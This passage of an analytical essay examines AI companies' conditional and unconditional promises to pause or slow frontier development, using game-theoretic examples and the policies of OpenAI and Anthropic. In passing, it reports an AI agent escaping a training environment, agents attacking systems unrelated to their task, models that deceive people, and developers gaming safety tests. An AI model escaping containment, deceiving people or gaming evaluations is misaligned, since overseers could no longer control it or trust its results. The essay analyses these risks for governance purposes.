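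This gives the clause some legal support. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, points out that the clause isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it would have to be to bind the company legally. The agreement with California requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but not before changing the Charter. California could probably take OpenAI to court if it stopped publishing the Charter, but making it help a competitor would be much harder because the clause leaves all the details for later. The competitor couldn't enforce the California agreement itself, because it isn't a party to it.

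OpenAI now describes its intentions more loosely. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the clause out of the five principles he set out in April. He wrote only that OpenAI expected that it would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before continuing. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter, which was still on the company's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to use its first annual report to confirm its commitment to the clause and describe how it was preparing to carry it out. The clause is still formally in place, but a rival would be unwise to slow down because of it.

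### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a more detailed commitment in 2023. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and used a failed safety test as the trigger:

1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer does the same with similar models and stops publishing related research.
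3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work when they reach an agreed safety standard, which may be stricter than the one the model failed.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models that people were already using. They can't restrict a model that anyone can download, so members of the scheme would have to stop releasing the weights of their most advanced models. That would be a large change for the Chinese companies whose best models are open-weight.

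Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who acts as judge and who imposes the penalty:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Contract** | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
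| **Shared auditor** | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Law** | An auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

They think governments should eventually require such pauses by law. Until then, they find the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would do much of what a law could do and companies might agree to it. They leave two important definitions to later research: how dangerous a model must be to fail, and which models count as similar. A narrow definition of similarity would let most rivals carry on, while a broad one would allow a single failure to stop the whole industry.

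OpenAI has already taken the second step without the third. Not For Private Gain reports that the company paused some training and testing in the summer of 2026 as Astra approached the Critical level, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". Under coordinated pausing, its rivals would have shared that burden.

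### Why promise early

Companies can gain most easily from such a promise before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two companies are racing with an equal chance of winning. Each values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0. If there is no disaster, racing is worth 60 on average. With a 40 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 36 (0.6 × 60).

Suppose a warning, such as a failed safety test, occurs in half of all such races. The risk of disaster is 70 percent with a warning and 10 percent without one, so the average is still 40 percent. After a warning, racing is worth only 18 (0.3 × 60). Joining a shared project is worth 63 to each company, perhaps because the project has a 10 percent risk of disaster and each company values its success at 70.

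If both companies promise to join after a warning, they get 63 when one occurs and 54 (0.9 × 60) when one doesn't. The promise raises the average value from 36 to 58.5.

With these figures, the companies would do even better to join immediately and get 63 in every case. A conditional promise is useful if they won't do that, perhaps because they doubt the danger or expect a shared project to be slow and bureaucratic. Waiting would also be better if joining without a warning were worth less than 54.

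A company with an even chance of winning doesn't have to believe the warning to prefer joining. Even with no risk of disaster, racing would be worth only 60 to it, which is less than 63. This changes once one company is clearly ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing if there is no disaster | Leader prefers to race if it thinks the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60 | Never |
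| **60%** | 68 | 7% |
| **75%** | 80 | 21% |
| **90%** | 92 | 32% |
| **100%** | 100 | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough in the race that both might accept such a promise now. A US government confident of beating China would be harder to persuade. A fair test is also easier to choose early, when nobody knows whose model will fail it first.

The disadvantage of promising early is that people don't yet know what the technology will look like, which may be one reason the Charter is so vague. Altman's new principles include "adaptability", and he expects OpenAI to change its positions as it learns more. A promise needs some room for better tests, but rivals can't rely on one that the company can rewrite alone. It would be safer to let the judge update the tests while the duty stays the same.

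### Why a leader might break its promise

Suppose the warning comes when one company is 90 percent sure of winning. It values racing at 92 times the chance of avoiding disaster, and joining at 63. If it accepts that the risk is 70 percent, racing is worth only 27.6, so it will join. But if it puts the risk below about 32 percent, racing is worth more than joining, and it will break its promise.

The leader could therefore break its promise while believing it was acting responsibly. Its engineers know the model better than anyone else, but they also have the most to gain from believing it is safe. According to Euronews, Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things".

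The leader could also reasonably argue that this race would have ended safely anyway. In 100 such races, the warning would occur in 50, and 15 of those 50 would have ended safely. Nobody could prove the leader wrong without letting the race continue.

If the companies expect this, the promise is worth less from the start. Suppose they think it will hold only half the time. In the other half, they will go on racing after a warning, which is worth 18 on average. The value of the promise then falls from 58.5 to 47.25.

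A pause, unlike a joint project, tempts the followers to cheat more than the leader. If a pause reduces the risk from 70 to 10 percent without changing anyone's chance of winning, the leader gets 82.8 (0.9 × 92) by pausing. Even if carrying on in secret would guarantee a win, the leader would do it only if it thought the risk was below about 17 percent. The follower has a 10 percent chance of winning and gets only 25.2 by pausing. If carrying on in secret would raise that chance to 50 percent, the follower would cheat unless it thought the risk was at least 58 percent. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the leader most closely in a joint project and the followers most closely in a pause.

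### Outside judges and penalties

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise, unlike a threat, becomes a burden to the person who made it when it succeeds, because the other side has done its part and the promise must be kept. Schelling argued that people can therefore gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. For example, a company can borrow money because a lender can sue it for not repaying the loan.

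An AI company can give up some of this freedom by letting someone else decide whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI's nonprofit has a partly independent judge, the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice. But Not For Private Gain found in September that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and it found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The committee's power to stop a release also doesn't let it make OpenAI join a rival's project.

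Outside assessors are more independent of the company. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. METR has already worked inside Anthropic. In 2023, when METR was called ARC Evals, Alaga and Schuett thought it was the only organisation that could serve as a shared auditor. For this work to lead to coordinated pausing, the companies would have to sign contracts requiring them all to pause if METR found a dangerous model at one of them.

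The auditor would also have to check that the model it tested was the one the developer released. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one outsiders had tested. An auditor can guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' weights. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, so the auditor would need to keep some tests secret.

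Even a good judge might need a penalty to enforce the decision. In the example, racing is worth 92 to the leader if there is no risk of disaster. A fine of 29 points would reduce that to 63, the same as joining, so the leader would have no reason to race whatever it thought of the risk. But the fine is more than a quarter of the value of winning, and a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore a court. To guard against this, the companies could deposit the money in advance. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that cloud providers could cut off computing power during a pause, though this would have less effect on Google, which owns its data centres.

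A reward might work better than a fine. If the shared project gave the leader 80 instead of 70 when it succeeded, joining would be worth 72 to the leader. The leader would then break its promise only if it thought the risk was below about 22 percent. If the follower's share fell to 60, joining would be worth 54 to it, still far more than it could expect from racing. But if companies knew that the leader would get a larger share, they would have a stronger reason to race until the warning came.

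### What the law can add

A law can impose penalties without waiting for companies to agree on them. But if it punishes companies only for breaking their own rules, they have a reason to write weaker rules. Not For Private Gain describes an example. In May 2026, OpenAI published a safety framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and it can face penalties in California if it breaks that framework. The new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level in areas such as cybersecurity. To prevent this, legislators would have to write both the trigger for stopping and the duty to stop into the law.

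Governments may also have to change competition law. Rivals that agree to stop releasing products might violate Article 101 of the EU's main treaty or the US Sherman Act, and American courts might not accept public benefit as a defence. To reduce this risk, Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make separate promises without discussing them, or communicate only through an auditor. They also advise companies not to retaliate against competitors that refuse to take part. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes promises harder to enforce because companies can't negotiate them together or put pressure on those who stay out. A government could solve the problem with an exemption, as the United States did for some companies that worked together during the COVID-19 pandemic.

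### Small steps and matching pledges

Schelling also recommended dividing a large agreement into smaller ones. Neither side then risks much at once, and each stands to lose future cooperation if it cheats. AI companies could start by sharing test results. They could later pause releases together, then pause training, and finally pool their chips and researchers.

This works less well near the end of a race, because a leader that expects to win before the next step has little future cooperation to lose. The companies should therefore take hard-to-reverse steps early, such as depositing money or giving outsiders the power to shut down a data centre. *AI 2040* uses a similar idea when it places each country's new data centres within easy reach of the other country. In a fast takeoff, the companies might have no time for any small steps they hadn't already taken.

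Companies may also be more willing to act if they know others will do the same. The economists Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested whether people behave this way in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). Participants in a game decided how much money to contribute to a group fund for each amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, though they tended to give slightly less than the others did. About a third gave nothing, regardless of how much the others gave.

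These small shortfalls can add up. If two companies took turns responding and each matched only 90 percent of the other's last effort, about 35 percent of the original effort would remain after ten responses. A pledge that set a fixed duty for everyone would avoid this decline.

A promise to pause if a rival does can also leave both companies waiting for the other to go first. An assurance contract solves this because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed, and then binds all of them at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each sign a pausing agreement that took effect only when all three had signed. Signing first would carry little risk, but the last company to sign could demand special terms. If the contract needed only two signatures, no single company could block it, but the company that didn't sign would be free to continue development.

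OpenAI now wants some kind of joint commitment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that AI companies would agree on these limits and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Anthropic has made conditional pledges too.

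### Moral hazard

A promise to cooperate later could encourage companies to take more risks now, just as insurance can make people less careful. In the worked example, this risk-taking would have to add a 38 percent chance of disaster before it outweighed the benefit of a promise that everyone kept. If the promise held only half the time, an extra 24 percent would be enough. If it never held, there would be no benefit to offset any extra risk. The most dangerous promise is therefore one that makes people feel safer but that the leader won't keep.

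Alaga and Schuett consider a similar objection, that coordinated pausing might create a false sense of security. They think this is unlikely because most experts already agree that AI safety needs many different measures. They also expect the scheme to make companies more careful, since one company's dangerous model could stop everyone's work. Each company would have a reason to make its own models pass and to share safety research with its competitors.

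The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If researchers spent the pause finding better ways to train AI, they might make very rapid progress once they could use all their chips again. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow this research as well as the release of new models. That would be hard to enforce, because some work on safety also makes models more capable.

### False alarms

Companies that are behind may benefit from a false alarm. Suppose the true risk is only 10 percent and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 82.8 points to the leader and 25.2 to the follower. If they joined a shared project instead, the leader would lose about 20 points and the follower would gain about 38. This gives the follower a reason to exaggerate the danger and the leader a reason to play it down.

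If each company hired its own auditor, a company that was behind might deliberately trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett also worry that a leader might trigger one to hold back its competitors. They recommend open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers to make this harder. The companies could also agree to a short automatic pause while a second team repeated the test, and join a shared project only if that team confirmed the result. A false alarm would then delay them by a few weeks, but they would remain independent.

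Even short pauses could help companies outside the scheme. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the danger of China catching up during an American pause, because they expected pauses to be short and American export controls to hold China back. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build the most advanced models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That last argument looks much weaker now that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models. With an American lead of four to eight months, a one-month pause over a false alarm could use up an eighth to a quarter of it. Unless Chinese companies joined the scheme, American companies could make only a few such mistakes before losing their lead.

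### Partners who refuse a latecomer

A promise to join a shared project is of little use if the other members won't accept the company that made it. They may not want to divide the benefits among more people, or they may fear that a former rival will steal their research. If OpenAI tried to keep its Charter promise, the leading project would have to decide whether to give a competitor's staff access to its most valuable models. It might want OpenAI to stop competing but not want its help.

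A company has much more to offer if it joins while it is still ahead than if it waits until it has lost its lead. The other members gain its chips and researchers, and they no longer have to race against it. Even if its own AI is too dangerous to use, they are probably safer with the company inside the project than outside. If it joins only after losing its lead, the others may feel that they can ignore it.

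The members could avoid this argument by agreeing on the terms of entry at the start. MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, for example, sets aside 23 percent of the votes to sell to later members. The founders could raise the price each year to reward those who join early. They could also offer limited membership, in which a latecomer stops training, accepts inspectors and receives a share of the profits but doesn't see the project's secrets. Arms-control treaties have accepted latecomers too, including France and China, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

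## What AI companies have promised

A company can promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, or only if they slow down too. It can also ask the government to slow everyone down, which binds nobody until officials or legislators act. Anthropic began in 2023 with an unconditional promise. In 2026 it replaced the most demanding parts with conditional promises and requests to government, and later took some smaller steps alone. OpenAI's 2026 statements include unconditional promises, conditional promises and requests to government.

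### Anthropic's first promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to pause if they weren't ready. The promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", as the company later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

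Anthropic's safeguards came in numbered levels. The company described the second and third in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need. It hoped that by the time those models arrived, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

Anthropic introduced the third level in May 2025, with filters to block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The level proved workable, and Anthropic (2026) judged its cost reasonable in a post explaining version 3.0 of the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's unilateral promise may therefore have influenced both its competitors and the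 law.

The plan for the higher levels worked less well. Anthropic's models began passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the danger was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models became available before such studies were complete. The lack of clear evidence made it hard to persuade other companies that it was time to act, and the US government showed little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

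### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels. Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from the steps it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. On its own, Anthropic plans to keep detailed records of its AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI, attempt unusually ambitious security projects and publish regular reports on risk. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and show that its own chief executive could not misuse the model. Many of Anthropic's plans for itself are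 public goals on which it will grade its progress, and it does not consider them "hard commitments".

Anthropic said it made the change because a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, although the old policy had been manageable so far.

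### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Conditions | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead** | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes its lead is significant. |
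| **Competitors are careful** | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does. |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | It has "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and would take it no more than comparable effort or cost. | Make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but not necessarily delay. |

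A company has a "highly capable" model in this sense if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares the speed of progress both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much to research.

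The second test may already be close to being met. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But METR used a different baseline, and its estimate was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure it chose.

Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, neither duty to delay necessarily applies. Anthropic is almost level with OpenAI, so it can't easily show that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The duty to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If there were three close competitors, each with an independent 70 percent chance of making a strong case for safety, the chance that all three could do so would be only 34 percent.

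The appendix doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the appendix, but it has not promised to. The omission follows from Anthropic's argument that a careful company shouldn't fall behind a careless one.

Anthropic also judges whether the conditions are met. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' AI is dangerous anyway. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. These experts can publish their disagreement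 but can't stop the company.

The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has revised it eight times since 2023, and some changes made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic specified that its models would not cross the research threshold if AI kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. This definition of runaway progress may be sensible, but a rival could not stop Anthropic from changing it again.

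### The June statements

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and promised to help build ways for companies to check that others had slowed down. If such checks existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). This commitment was narrower than Fortune (2026) suggested when it described the report as "urging an industrywide pause".

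This depends on rivals and on a verification system that nobody has built. The word "expect" makes it a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour rather than a firm promise. It is also unclear which developers are "near" the frontier, and whether Chinese companies four to eight months behind would count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes another passage in which Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". A Chinese refusal alone could therefore keep the condition from being met.

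OpenAI preferred to let governments decide the pace of AI. In a proposal for federal rules on 3 June, summarised by MLex (2026), it argued that the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Five days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. But the first goal they set for OpenAI in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) was to build an automated AI researcher, which they argued people would need to solve alignment. They thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They were therefore asking for a way to slow AI research while trying to speed up their own.

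Both companies made further requests over the following weeks. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set safety standards and give countries and companies access to AI if they followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). MacAskill's plan for an AGI project also offers access as a reward for accepting limits.

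Employees made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July. More than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers could not commit their employers to using these tools. One of them was Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

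### September: what one company can do alone

On 9 September, OpenAI promised to "slow or stop" systems it could not sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This promise does not depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI's pauses in the summer and later in September are evidence that it had substance. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable. Lehane also said the company's safety framework required such a pause, although the May version of the framework had dropped the commitment to stop development at a critical level.

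In the same statement, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules and governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop. It also offered to start work on voluntary standards with other companies, "with or without government support". This was a change of emphasis from June, when it had insisted that governments must ultimately decide.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

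He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. He proposed three steps:

1. **Alone:** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
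2. **Among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law makes this difficult.
3. **Globally:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. The other two need rivals or governments to act. But the first step could make later promises more believable, since outsiders inside a company can see things that a published test can't reveal. Amodei compared these outsiders to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

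Anthropic kept this promise by bringing in evaluators that autumn. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, after the White House accord had encouraged the practice across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, although its influence is hard to separate from the government's.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that two other chief executives, Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the essay. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. Their support made coordination more plausible, but a company gives up little by endorsing a plan that depends on others.

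### November: a delay and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei asked legislators for a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

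Anthropic also acted alone. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety and security were not good enough by then. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

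Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the usual rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost tied, so a delay of that length could keep Anthropic out of first place. The delay is stronger evidence of restraint than any statement about what the company would do later.

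The new waiting period is much less demanding. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research and continue its other work with older models. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

The wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because research continues with the old model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the delay is 2.8 days. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommended would delay progress by 12 to 18 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, even the 14-day wait would delay progress by 11.2 days. The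 policy would therefore matter most if a single model brought a sudden jump in research speed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the offer was far too small. He supposed that six more generations of Claude separated the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days, compared with about 12 to 18 months if Anthropic waited 60 to 90 days each time. But even a short wait gives evaluators some time to examine a model before it helps to train its successor, and Anthropic would lose more by waiting longer if OpenAI did not do the same.

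### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Taken literally, the promise is unconditional, but it would have no effect until OpenAI decided that a project threatened human control. In the same essay, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

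The proposed limits on capability would require agreement among rival companies. Altman and Brockman want these limits even if researchers solve alignment, because an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

To apply such limits, companies need a common measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about 10. A better model gives the correct words higher chances and so has a lower perplexity, which means a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

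Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to complete tasks. A company could then produce a much more capable agent without improving its ability to predict text. Kaplan's objections concern the measure, so they don't rule out an agreement based on a better one.

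### How firm the promises are

The main statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Kind | Trigger | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 2023 policy** | Unconditional | A model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards | Anthropic |
| **Anthropic's current duties to delay** | Conditional on rivals | A clear lead, or evidence that all close competitors are careful | Anthropic |
| **Anthropic's June statement** | Conditional on rivals | Other leading developers verifiably slow down or pause | Nobody yet |
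| **The July letter** | Request to government | None | None |
| **OpenAI's September promise** | Unconditional | An unacceptable safety risk | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Unconditional | Anthropic finishes training a frontier model | Anthropic, with outside evaluators able to check |
| **OpenAI's proposed limits** | Conditional on rivals | A model reaches an agreed level of capability | Not yet decided |

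The 14-day wait comes closest to a proper commitment. Its trigger is an event that happens regularly, the duty is specific, and evaluators with good access could notice if staff used the new model too soon. But it requires very little of the company. The promises that would matter more in a crisis, such as OpenAI's promise to slow or stop, depend on the company's judgements about itself.

None of these statements sets a penalty for breaking it. A company that broke one might still lose employees, customers or public trust, and regulators might be more inclined to impose rules on it. The law could add to these consequences, but Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet some of its legal obligations, so a court may have little reason to enforce the voluntary policy. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei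 used his November essay to oppose weakening companies' legal responsibility for harm and to argue that obeying a new safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Such liability would punish a company for harm caused by its carelessness, but not for breaking the promise itself.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the consequences of changing a promise. In February, it dropped the unconditional duty to pause from its first promise and drew strong criticism, but it still went public in November in a record-breaking debut. Investors evidently did not see the change as a serious problem, or thought a company free to keep up with its rivals was worth more.

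### Whether Anthropic would still pause

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did so. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements agree about feasibility, because the June statement applied only if a pause could be verified, and nobody can yet verify a worldwide pause.

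They are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be good. Amodei gave three reasons against one: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The first reason would be much weaker if China paused too and inspectors could confirm it, but the other two would remain. If Amodei still found those two convincing, Anthropic would have a reason not to pause even after its June condition had been met.

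Anthropic said in June that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause", so it could keep to that statement by slowing down without pausing. Slowing down also fits Amodei's support for pacing. A rival should therefore expect Anthropic to accept a verified slowdown, but be less confident that it would accept a complete stop.

Amodei added that if Anthropic came to believe it was wrong about these things, "we would stop". This sounds stronger than the June statement because it doesn't mention rivals. But it depends on what Anthropic believes, and the company's scaling policy gives a reason to keep going even if the industry as a whole is creating high risk. Anthropic has not said whether it would stop if it thought its next model was too dangerous but expected OpenAI to build a similar one anyway.

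### Could a company simply stop?

Some critics think companies use coordination as an excuse. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After the November essay he changed the figure to 85 and wrote that the driver needed to stop.

Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it says, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China.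 He thinks Amodei expects too much from a domestic slowdown.

Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported the same argument in June. This is a strong argument against Anthropic stopping permanently on its own while OpenAI is equally advanced.

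Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is weaker against a short pause or a joint one. The company's six-week delay shows that it can wait for a limited time without leaving the race. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped together, Google would be the only other American company close to them, so an agreement among the three could achieve a lot. Lifland also proposes using a pause to open negotiations with China, which the argument doesn't fully address. The American lead of several months would limit how long that pause could safely last.

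In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually make a race safer. One company could therefore make the race safer by leaving, even if no others followed. But every team in that model has the same attitude to risk, so the result might be different if the most careful team left.

The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic reduces the danger by staying at the frontier. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices as a result. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and that its safety standards are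 still far too low. Amodei says the method works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic could probably give up some speed without losing all its influence.

### Self-interest

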